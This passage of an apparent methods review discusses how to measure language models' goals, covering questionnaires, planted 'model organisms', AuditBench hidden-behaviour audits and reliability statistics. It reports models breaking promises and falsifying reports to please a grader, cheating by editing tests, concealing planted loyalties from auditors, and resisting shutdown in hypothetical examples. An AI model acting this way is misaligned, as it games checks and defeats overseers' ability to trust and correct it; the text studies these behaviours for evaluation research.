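A factor can be very stable and still fail the first two tests. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras removed each developer's models in turn, and at least 90% of the questionnaire items stayed with their original factor. But the factors barely predicted human ratings of behaviour, and the models ranked differently on direct statements than on concrete situations. Contreras suggests that training gives models a coherent way of describing themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. The factors would then reflect a real disposition in how models describe themselves.

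Responsiveness is harder to classify. Its self-report scores correlated with ratings by language-model judges, and the correlation rose from .53 to .67 after Contreras controlled for response length, formatting and exclamation marks. The factor therefore predicts something outside the questionnaire, although human raters of the same responses mostly didn't see it.

The first test requires separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that in a shared conversation, the questions may prompt the behaviour, or the model may endorse whatever policy the prompt presents. The links for honesty and implicit bias did persist across conversations, but they came from a small subset of models.

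### Two dimensions of self-description

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, applied the tests of format and intervention to a questionnaire factor. Earlier work had found one dominant dimension in language models' answers to human questionnaires, which was how far a model presents itself as having experiences. Plisiecki and colleagues argue that it combines two constructs:

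- **Unsafe self-claims** are statements that assistants usually learn to avoid, about distress, loss of control, personal flaws or ambitions such as gaining power.
- **Warm self-claims** are statements about happiness, affection, absorption and a meaningful life.

The researchers wrote three forms of the questionnaire that shared no text. The first used the original items, the second paraphrased them, and the third contained new statements written from a definition of the topic. For example, the first form had "Unable to relax," the second had "I find it hard to relax," and the third had "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong." Each form had 24 items per construct, and every model answered each item in a separate conversation.

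Across 41 models, scores for the same construct correlated at .84 between forms, while scores for different constructs correlated at .27. A habit tied to particular sentences can't explain the .84 correlation.

A tendency to agree with items could have raised these correlations. Only 4 of the 24 items on each scale were reverse-keyed, so scoring left (20 − 4) ÷ 24, or two-thirds, of any such bias in place. But this bias would raise the correlations between constructs about as much as those within them, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between .84 and .27.

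Factor models gave weaker evidence for the split. In a second sample of 183 models, two factors fitted only modestly better than one (CFI .90 against .87), and the two factors correlated at .83. Plisiecki and colleagues attribute this overlap to response style. The correlation between the scale scores was .36, and it fell to .03 when they controlled for agreement with pairs of contradictory statements. That control used only four items, and they caution that it may not remove all of the bias.

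The intervention was post-training, the stage at which developers turn a base model that continues text into an assistant. The second sample came from 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations, but 23 of the models gave too few valid answers to score. The researchers could measure 67 of the models in the sample both before and after post-training. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Change after post-training | Unsafe self-claims | Warm self-claims |
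|---|---|---|
| Average | +.04 | +.20 |
| Organisations whose models rose on average | 7 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Warm self-claims rose in 62 of the 67 pairs. Unsafe self-claims rose in some pairs and fell in others, with changes ranging from −.39 to +.41. After the researchers controlled for changes in agreement bias, the changes on the two scales were uncorrelated (−.03). Larger models made fewer unsafe self-claims, but only after post-training. The correlation with size was +.11 among base models and −.42 among post-trained ones. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, but larger post-trained models scored lower on the unsafe scale in all 11 organisations.

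These results are hard to explain with one construct, but the intervention also changed the method. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the software forced them to answer with a number on the scale, while post-trained models replied in chat as usual. The change in warm self-claims therefore combines the effects of training and format. Plisiecki and colleagues found similar loadings for this scale before and after training and concluded that the comparison was sound, but comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

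The 41 models also answered as a typical person instead of as themselves. The quarter with the lowest scores for unsafe self-claims endorsed distress items at .19 as themselves and .47 as a typical person, while the highest quarter barely changed, from .54 to .58. Low scorers could evidently produce such statements but didn't apply them to themselves, which fits a learned policy about self-description.

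All of this evidence comes from self-report. The three forms differ in wording, but the model rates statements in each, so their agreement is close to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability. A model that rejects "Gaining power is one of my ambitions" might still seek power when acting as an agent. Plisiecki and colleagues limit their claims to self-presentation and leave open whether the training that suppresses a model's unsafe claims about itself also changes its behaviour.

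### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Post-training alters many things at once, whereas Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to alter a single belief. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automated process) scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to pursue what its developers want or what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals produce the same behaviour, so correlational data can't separate them.

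The experiment makes the two goals conflict:

1. The researchers write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses a given style.

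If the code follows the grader's preference in both copies, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Planting a belief about only one party had not worked, because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool, but needs that tool to finish its task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having opposite preferences between honesty and task completion.

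| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. In 14 coding tests, beliefs about the grader also had a growing effect on behaviour during training, while the effect of conflicts between users, leadership and EU law stayed about the same. This comparison works like a test of discriminant validity, because it suggests that later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to every stated preference.

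The result is stronger evidence about what causes behaviour than a correlation between two scores, because the researchers changed the supposed cause. But training on the documents may have altered the models in other ways, and models didn't always recall the planted beliefs during a task, so a null result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and they tested mostly short coding tasks, so the result may not extend to other situations. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

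### Scoring measures against a planted goal

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose goals they already knew. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Researchers call models deliberately altered in this way "model organisms". The method identified the right party for the grader and leadership models in all four sets of coding tasks. For the user model, it succeeded on short Python problems, but on the other three sets the model leaned slightly towards the grader.

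The researchers attribute the failure to the planted goal. The original model already favoured the grader, and separate checks showed that the user model had learned its goal least well. The user model did move towards the user compared with the original. But a measure biased towards the grader could produce the same failure, so a planted goal is a useful standard only if researchers know that the planting worked.

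Giving a model random preferences makes it easier to check whether its self-reports match its choices only because both follow common sense. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. The training data never included the random weights each character gave to five attributes. The weights inferred from the models' new choices correlated with the random ones at .84 and .87. In separate conversations, the models reported weights that correlated with the inferred ones at .54 and .50. Reports from models without this training were almost unrelated to the trained models' inferred weights (.10 and −.01), so common sense doesn't explain the agreement.

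Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and followed one through training.

| Stage of training, Qwen3 32B | Choices and planted weights | Self-reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | .82 | .25 |
| Later | .92 | .83 |

Training had instilled only one set of preferences, and the self-reports later came to match it without any training in self-report. A team that tested only the earlier version might have wrongly concluded from the .25 that self-report and behaviour measured different preferences. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the self-reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which random error alone can't explain.

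Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of accurate self-report. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, and measured which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged .34 in accurate reporters and .08 in inaccurate ones. But all the accurate reporters started from the later version and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the two versions.

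Other researchers score tools by whether they can identify a hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Adding the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

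The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but its gains were modest on models trained on examples of it. Tools that read or alter activations also helped more with document-trained models. When the training against confession was milder, they raised success on average from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% for example-trained ones.

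The accuracy of trained self-reports also depends on the behaviour being reported. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that makes models report behaviours they have learned, and it outperformed the other tools on AuditBench. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried it on seven other planted behaviours, and its rate of correct reports ranged from 1.00 to 0.00. Where it failed completely, it named wrong behaviours more than 95% of the time. A self-report can therefore be wrong even when it is confident and consistent, and researchers may not notice unless they already know what the model has learned.

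The models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) resemble the running example. Three of the five planted dispositions are avoiding shutdown, sycophancy and stopping tasks early. Each appears only when the prompt suggests little oversight, and each model has a control trained on the same prompts with acceptable answers. A team could give all the models and controls the same questionnaire, scenarios and probes. If the questionnaire score for self-preservation rose only in the model trained to avoid shutdown, the score would have discriminant validity. If it also rose in the sycophantic model, the score might reflect bad behaviour in general.

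### Whether planted goals resemble ordinary ones

A measure that recovers a planted goal may still miss one that arises in ordinary training. Planting a goal usually involves brief training on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models altered in this way. Such traces could make planted goals unusually easy to read from activations. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the loyalties they planted were surface-level patterns rather than deep preferences.

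Planted goals can also be harder to find than ordinary ones. The AuditBench models often confessed until the researchers trained them not to, and a model whose goal arose by accident may have had no such training. Kutsyk and Zieliński's tool found all seven of their planted behaviours, but it needs the data used to plant them, and a goal that emerges gradually over a long training run has no small data set of its own.

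Some evidence suggests that results from planted goals carry over to goals that were not planted. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their planted preferences accurately, the models also became better at reporting preferences they already had. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding code that passed automated tests. The models learned to cheat by editing the tests, and nobody had given them examples of pleasing a grader. In a comparison of coding styles, the gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The training of these models was closer to ordinary training than the training used to plant loyalties, but the researchers had no independent record of the models' goals to compare with the scores.

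Researchers usually check behaviour to confirm that they have planted a goal, so a questionnaire or probe that disagrees with behaviour looks invalid almost by definition. Models that use behaviour as the reference method have the same weakness. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting the same goal in different ways, through documents, examples and rewards, and by checking behaviour in situations unlike those used for training. A measure that recovers the goal only when it was planted in one way may be detecting the training procedure instead.

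## Differences between models and differences within one model

Researchers can plant a goal in one model and check whether a measure recovers it. Most of the factors described earlier, however, come from data in which each row is a model and correlations are calculated across models. These factors describe how models differ from one another, whereas a company may want to know what drives the one agent it has deployed.

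### What a factor across models describes

Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use typing to show that differences between people can follow the opposite pattern from changes within one person. People who type faster usually make fewer mistakes, because good typists are both fast and accurate. But those same people make more mistakes when they have to type faster than usual.

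*A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (Molenaar, 2004) makes the general argument that results from many people at one moment apply to one person over time only if the process being studied is ergodic ("idiographic" means concerned with the single case). *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that an ergodic process must be both stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for every person.

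Homogeneity fails even if people differ only in their averages, so it fails for any trait on which people stably differ. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009) that analyses of differences between people rarely apply to the individual.

The number of factors can differ between the two levels too. Molenaar and colleagues simulated people who each had a different factor structure, some with one factor and others with more. A one- or two-factor model still fitted the differences between these people very well.

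Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argued that differences in a latent variable may cause differences in test scores between people even if the variable has no causal role inside any one person. Weinberger objected that a variable that causes something in a population must also do so in at least one of its members. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) defends the 2003 conclusion, replying that a person's position on a factor is only relative. A position of 1 means that 84% of the population are lower, so a person can fall from 1 to 0 without changing if everyone else improves. But Borsboom finds this purely comparative reading unsatisfying because it makes little sense of ordinary research, such as studies of how antidepressants affect depression.

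Such a fall could easily happen with language models because developers keep releasing new ones. An older model's score on a general factor, such as the one Petrova and Burden reported for alignment, could drop while its behaviour stays the same.

### Opposite correlations at the two levels

Suppose a team measures self-preservation in three models at three levels of stakes. It uses a questionnaire and a set of scenarios, both scored from 1 to 7. Each cell of the table gives the questionnaire score, then the scenario score.

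| Model | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| B | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| C | 7, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 7 | 6, 6 |

Within each column, models with higher questionnaire scores also have higher scenario scores, with a correlation of 1. Within each row, the questionnaire score falls as the scenario score rises, with a correlation of −1. The correlation across all nine pairs is .60, which describes neither the differences between models nor the differences within one model. This could happen if some models are more self-preserving than others, but higher stakes make every model protect itself more in the scenarios and report less self-preservation on the questionnaire.

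*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2009) treats such reversals as cases of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every subgroup reverses when researchers combine the subgroups.

A team choosing between the three models could rely on the questionnaire, because it ranks them correctly. But if the team used it to monitor a single agent, the answers would become more reassuring just as the agent began to resist.

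### Goals that produce no factor

Now suppose ten models all resist shutdown in 90% of episodes when they have an unfinished task and 10% when they don't. If the team runs equal numbers of both, every model resists in 50% of episodes overall. As with the fifteen identical copies described earlier, the models don't differ, so there is nothing to correlate. A limited number of episodes would produce small chance differences between models, but these would correlate with other measures at about zero. The matrix would show no sign of the goal, even though an unfinished task raises resistance by 80 percentage points in every model.

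Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues point out that research on individual differences consistently gives null results in a fully homogeneous population. This seriously limits research on language models, because developers use similar data and training methods. A matrix across models might not detect a goal that nearly all models learn, such as pleasing a grader.

Studying one model across many contexts has a similar limitation, because a goal that is equally strong in every context produces no variation there.

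| | Equally strong in every context | Varies with context |
|---|---|---|
| **Equally strong in every model** | No factor at either level | A factor within models only |
| **Differs between models** | A factor between models only | Possible factors at both levels |

Analysing correlations will not reveal a goal that is equally strong in every model and context. Researchers would have to look at the average level of the behaviour, or intervene on its supposed cause, as Højmark and colleagues did when they changed models' beliefs about the grader.

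### Factor analysis of a single model

The psychologist Raymond Cattell pictured psychological data as a box whose three sides are people, variables and occasions. Most studies measure many people on one occasion. Researchers can also factor analyse data from one person on many occasions, which Cattell called P-technique.

For a language model, the rows could be 200 contexts that differ in task, system prompt, tools and stakes, and the columns could be the nine scores of the running example. The team correlates the columns and fits a factor model with the same equations as before. A factor now represents something that varies across contexts within that model. If the three scores for self-preservation load on one factor and the three for seeking approval load on another, the two goals vary at least partly independently in this model. A constant habit of agreeing with statements does not affect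 the correlations, because it raises the questionnaire scores equally in every row, but a method effect that changes with context still can.

With people, the occasions are often successive days, and yesterday's mood can affect today's. Psychologists therefore use dynamic factor models, which include the effect of each occasion on the next. A language model without a memory can start every conversation from the same state, so the order of the rows doesn't matter. The team can also give the questionnaire to one copy of the model and the scenario to another copy with the same context, so that neither measure affects the other. Successive turns in one conversation, which Martorell and Bianchi recorded, are more like successive days, because the earlier turns remain in the context.

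Restarting a model doesn't automatically create a new occasion of the kind factor analysis needs. If a team samples the same prompt again, only the random choice of words changes, so the differences between samples are random error. Kocielnik and colleagues also varied the temperature (how random the choice of words is), the random seed and a short system prompt. When they repeated each combination in a new conversation, models' scores on the Big Five trait of openness correlated with the earlier scores at only .01. The differences between settings were almost pure noise, so factor analysis of them would not have revealed meaningful patterns. When they instead had the models play 30 different characters, the correlation between repetitions was .61. A team should therefore run every context at least twice and check that the differences between contexts recur.

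In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had language models play police officers with different backgrounds and choose what to do in law-enforcement scenarios. They focused mainly on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and fitted a latent variable model to the choices. The resulting factors describe how the characters differ, but the model's own behaviour may vary along other dimensions when it isn't playing a character.

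The software around a model can also affect its scores. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4o-mini and to an agent built on it with the AutoGen framework. They repeated the questionnaire after telling each that it was in a particular place, such as a bar or a workplace. Conscientiousness scores, which can reach 60, typically fell by about 2 points for GPT-4o-mini, but the AutoGen agent's fell by nearly 20 in several locations. A team studying a deployed agent should therefore test the whole system.

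Researchers can also look for a cause inside a single model. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that were active for one reaction but not the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others, and the counts were similar after paraphrasing (349 and 20).

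Strengthening or weakening the chosen features shifted the model's choices towards or away from the trait in a separate set of situations. Comparing different models could not provide this evidence of a cause within one model. However, a feature that changes behaviour when researchers alter it may not be the reason the behaviour varies between contexts in ordinary use.

### Estimating both levels together

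If a team has measured many models in many contexts, it can use a multilevel factor model. The equation for one score of model *i* in context *j* is:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *λ*_B*η*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *λ*_W*ω*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is the overall average, *η*ᵢ is the model's position on the between-model factor, and *u*ᵢ is the rest of the model's stable difference from other models. The within-model factor *ω*ᵢⱼ changes with the context, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is what remains, including random error. Each score has one loading for differences between models (*λ*_B) and another for differences within a model (*λ*_W).

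The stable and changing parts are uncorrelated, so their variances and covariances sum to the totals. In the table with three models, each measure has a variance of 2.67 between models and .67 within them. The covariance of the two measures is 2.67 between models and −.67 within them. The total covariance is therefore 2.00 and the total variance 3.33, which gives the overall correlation of .60. A multilevel factor model fits separate structures to the between-model and within-model parts, so covariances with opposite signs no longer offset each other.

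The team can then test whether the loadings are the same within models and between them. If they are, the way one model changes between contexts resembles the way models differ. Height works like this in people, because platform shoes help someone reach a shelf just as being taller would. The team can't assume that a model's goals work the same way. Extra contexts improve the estimates within each model, but the team still has only one row of data per model for estimating the differences between models.

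Kocielnik and colleagues used a simpler regression with the same logic, predicting behaviour from a model's average questionnaire score and from how far each score was above or below that average. For the eight combinations of a Big Five trait and a task, the coefficients within models were all between −.05 and .05. Some of the coefficients between models were much larger. Models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks in a card game on average (a coefficient of .63 in the predicted direction, *p* = .003). But an individual model's risk-taking did not change with its neuroticism score from one setting to another.

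The result shows that a relation between models need not hold within any of them, but the study had only 11 models. Another large coefficient between models went against theory, because models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias. The weak results within models may also be partly due to the settings, which produced no repeatable differences in openness.

Borsboom and Haslbeck argue that a theory can connect differences between individuals to changes within one individual, even when researchers can't infer one directly from the other. Most of the evidence that smoking causes cancer, for example, comes from differences between people. The theory that agents resist shutdown in order to finish their tasks predicts that each model will resist more when its task is unfinished. If models also differ in how strongly they pursue tasks, the theory predicts that the most persistent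 ones will resist most. A team that found only the first pattern would need another explanation for why some models resist more than others.

### Self-report and behaviour in eleven models

Kocielnik and colleagues gave their 11 models two versions of the specific questionnaire for each of four tasks. Each version asked about one of two policies, such as using independent judgement or deferring to others when uncertain, and the researchers scored how well the model's behaviour matched that policy. With 27 settings, this gave roughly 54 observations for each model's correlation.

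In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree and answered again. In the honesty task, it rated its confidence in factual answers and then rated it again on review. The other two tasks were the card game and a word-association test of implicit bias. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behaviour in shared conversations predicted its behaviour in separate ones, under matching settings.

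| Task | Self-report and behaviour, shared conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in shared and separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The average correlation of .40 for the first three tasks in shared conversations is within the range for people's intentions and behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for it. One is a common cause, a stable state of the model that shapes both its answers and its behaviour. The other is priming, the influence of earlier answers still in the prompt. When answers and behaviour come from separate conversations, the correlation should persist if it reflects a common cause and disappear if it reflects priming.

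The sycophancy results are consistent with priming. The models' stated intentions were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (.59), but their behaviour was not. After questions about independent judgement, the models almost never gave way to the other opinion. They gave way 43% of the time after questions about deferring, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation. Even a Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither policy, reduced the rate to 17%.

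The honesty and implicit bias results fit a common cause better, but the correlation for implicit bias is negative. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changes models' stated views on bias more than it changes their associations. The scoring may be a simpler explanation for the negative sign. The models' associations were stereotyped whichever policy the questionnaire described. If models endorse the unbiased policy more strongly but their answers always match the fast, intuitive policy better, the correlation will be negative. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model becomes more biased whenever its stated intention to be fair gets stronger.

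The scatter plots support this reading. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the observations form two separate clouds, one for each policy, so the 54 observations amount to little more than two distinct cases. Self-report and behaviour rose and fell together within each policy only in the card game. Larger changes in stated intention between the two policies also went with larger changes in behaviour in the card game (correlation of .46), but not in sycophancy (−.02).

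The averages also hide large differences between models. The honesty correlation of .53 in separate conversations comes mostly from three models, at .86, .95 and .97, while seven others were at .15 or below. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. The models therefore do not meet Molenaar's homogeneity condition, and a multilevel factor model that assumes the same within-model loadings for every model would describe few of them well.

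Asking models to play characters made their self-reports more repeatable, but no model gained a clear link between its self-reports and its behaviour.

### Single acts and stable averages

Psychologists have long debated whether people behave consistently across situations. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that broad traits poorly predict what a person does in a particular situation. Seymour Epstein replied that behaviour becomes much more stable when researchers average it over many occasions. William Fleeson later described a trait as a distribution of states. In his account, a person's states can vary widely from hour to hour while their average stays much the same.

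Data from Kocielnik and colleagues show a similar contrast in language models. The table gives the share of variance in behaviour that comes from differences between models. In the first column, each score summarises a model's behaviour under one setting. In the second, each trial or question has its own score, except for risk-taking, which still has one score per setting.

| Behaviour | Scores per setting, shared conversations | Mostly single trials, separate conversations with characters |
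|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 54% | 80% |
| Sycophancy | 29% | 16% |
| Honesty: change in confidence | 83% | 13% |
| Honesty: consistency of confidence | 82% | 12% |
| Stereotyping | 48% | 4% |

The share fell for every behaviour except risk-taking, the only one that had a score per setting in both columns. The comparison is rough because the two data sets also differ in other ways, but counting single trials probably explains much of the fall. A single answer about confidence depends far more on the question and on chance than on which model gave it. Yet the models' ranking was almost perfectly consistent in both data sets, with an index of .98 or higher for every behaviour. A model's average can therefore reliably show how it compares with other models, even if it poorly predicts what the model will do next.

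Stereotyping is close to being a tendency that all models share. Most models scored near the top of the scale, and differences between models accounted for only 4% of the variance in single trials. A factor analysis across models could therefore easily miss this tendency, even though it was strong in nearly all of them.

Repeated testing in one context can also make a model look more stable than it is. Yu and colleagues measured each system's Big Five scores five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. The scores changed when the prompt described a divorce or the loss of a job. These were self-reports about imagined events, so they may not reflect changes in behaviour. A team that wants a stable average for an agent's goal should measure it across the situations in which the agent will work, because repeated measurements in one situation give a precise estimate only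 for that situation.

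## How many contexts, methods and models the analysis needs

To get a stable average for each model, a team has to decide how many contexts to use and how often to repeat each one. It also needs enough methods to separate goals from method effects, and enough models to estimate the correlations between scores.

### Contexts and repeats

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance of scores according to its sources. If every model runs several times in every context, there are four parts:

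- The model part is the stable difference between models, which the team wants to measure.
- The context part comes from contexts that raise or lower every model's score alike.
- The model-by-context part comes from contexts that affect some models more than others.
- The residual part is whatever changes when the same model runs again in the same context.

The context part doesn't affect the ranking of models if they all run in the same contexts. The reliability of a model's average for the purpose of ranking is therefore:

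reliability = model ÷ (model + model-by-context ÷ contexts + residual ÷ (contexts × runs per context))

Suppose the model variance for the self-preservation scenarios is .2, the model-by-context variance is .3 and the residual variance is .5. A team can run each model 50 times.

| Contexts | Runs per context | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | .39 |
| 10 | 5 | .83 |
| 25 | 2 | .90 |
| 50 | 1 | .93 |

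With one context, the result is .2 ÷ (.2 + .3 + .01) = .39, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to .40. The team might not notice the problem, because two sets of 50 runs in that context would correlate at .98. With ten contexts, the result is .2 ÷ (.2 + .03 + .01) = .83.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the same problem with simulated ratings of 120 requests written by English learners. Three language models rated each request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated ratings by one model with one wording agreed at .91 to .94, but a single rating had a reliability of only .74 as a guide to ratings from other models and wordings. Five repeats raised that reliability to .78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to .88.

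Real repeats can add even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. By contrast, *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, reports more variation between repeated trials of a scenario than between scenarios on all nine of its measures. A team should therefore estimate the variances in a pilot study. The pilot must run each model at least twice in each context to separate the model-by-context variance from the residual.

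For a fixed number of runs, new contexts always improve reliability at least as much as repeats do, since every new context also brings a new run. The reason to repeat is cost. Spending is most efficient when the number of runs per context is about:

√[(residual ÷ model-by-context) × (cost of writing a context ÷ cost of running it once on every model)]

If writing a context costs ten times as much as running it once on every model, the best number of runs per context is √(.5 ÷ .3 × 10), or about four.

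Claims about levels, such as "this model resists in fewer than 10% of episodes", need more contexts than claims about rankings do. A different set of contexts could have raised or lowered every score, so context variance counts as error for levels. If the context variance is .4, using ten contexts adds .04 to the error variance, and reliability falls from .83 to .71.

Reliability also depends on how far the team wants to generalise. If an agent will only ever work in the ten contexts tested, its reactions to them are part of what the team wants to measure, so the reliability is (.2 + .03) ÷ .24, or .96. The team can't use that figure to make claims about other contexts.

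### Sampling contexts from a defined range

The formula assumes that the contexts are a random sample from the range the team cares about. Scenarios that researchers choose because they produced striking behaviour or were easy to write are not a random sample.

A team can define the range of contexts by listing the features that might matter and the values each can take. For example, six kinds of task, four system prompts, three sets of tools, three levels of stakes, and the presence or absence of signs of a test give 432 combinations. The team removes any that make no sense and draws, say, 24 of the rest at random, so that each value appears about equally often. If it wants to predict behaviour in ordinary use, it should instead draw common combinations more often or give them more weight in the average.

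The range must also exclude changes to the construct. Kishore points out that adding a criterion when rewording an instrument makes it a new instrument, and that near-identical rewordings make the results look more general than they are. In a study of self-preservation, replacing "deletion" with "restriction" may change what the scenario measures, so the team has to decide beforehand whether to include both in the range.

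Scenarios that share a template are partly repeats of one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends the same correction for prompts that Kohli used for judges, which is to divide their number by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters

If a team writes six scenarios from each of four templates, and scores within a template correlate at .3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × .3 = 2.5, so the 24 scenarios provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The correction can be much larger. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, about 45 questions were based on each rule, and answers to questions based on the same rule correlated at about .90. The effective number of questions was about 130, a fortieth of the total, and after the correction the three leading models were no longer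 statistically distinguishable.

### Three goals, three methods and two indicators of each pair

A factor model with correlated traits (here, goals) and correlated methods needs at least three of each. With two goals and two methods, the four scores have 10 variances and covariances, but the model has 14 parameters. Adding either a third goal or a third method gives 21 variances and covariances for 22 parameters, still one too few. With three goals and three methods, there are 45 variances and covariances for 33 parameters.

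Each combination of goal and method should also have at least two indicators. With only one, anything specific to that combination can't be distinguished from random error. Two indicators for each of the nine combinations give 18 scores, which have 171 variances and covariances. A model with nine correlated factors has 72 parameters, which leaves 99 degrees of freedom.

The two indicators should differ in form, such as rated statements and choices between paired statements. If they barely correlate after correction for random error, they belong to two methods, like the direct and situation items in Contreras's questionnaire.

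Methods should share as few sources of error as possible, and different language models don't count as independent methods. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models agreed with one another more than with trained human raters. Combining their ratings made them match pupils' learning less well, even when only unanimous judgements were counted. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, so changing either would have left most of the error in place.

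Other studies had similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 and Claude models choosing the same wrong answers to science questions with high confidence, although that comparison used only 46 questions.

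For the running example, this means scoring the scenarios from tool logs by fixed rules wherever possible. If a language model has to judge some episodes, people should also score a sample of them. The team should train its probes on texts labelled by people or by construction, not on texts labelled by that judge or on the models' questionnaire answers. Otherwise, agreement between a probe and another method could come from the probe's training data.

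### How many models a correlation needs

To find the uncertainty of a correlation *r*, researchers usually convert it to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)], which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*N* − 3) for *N* independent models. A correlation of .30 gives a *z* of .31. With 25 models the standard error is .21, so the 95% interval runs from −.11 to .73 on the *z* scale, or from −.11 to .62 as a correlation.

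Detecting a correlation of .30 with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result) requires about 85 models. The formula for the number of models is [(1.96 + .84) ÷ *z*]² + 3, where *z* is the Fisher transformation of the correlation.

| Independent models | 95% interval around .30 | Power to detect .30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −.11 to .62 | 31% |
| 50 | .02 to .53 | 56% |
| 85 | .09 to .48 | 80% |
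| 200 | .17 to .42 | 99% |

Published studies are often near the top of this table. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* estimates that confirming the correlation of .40 between self-reported and rated verbosity would require about 50 models.

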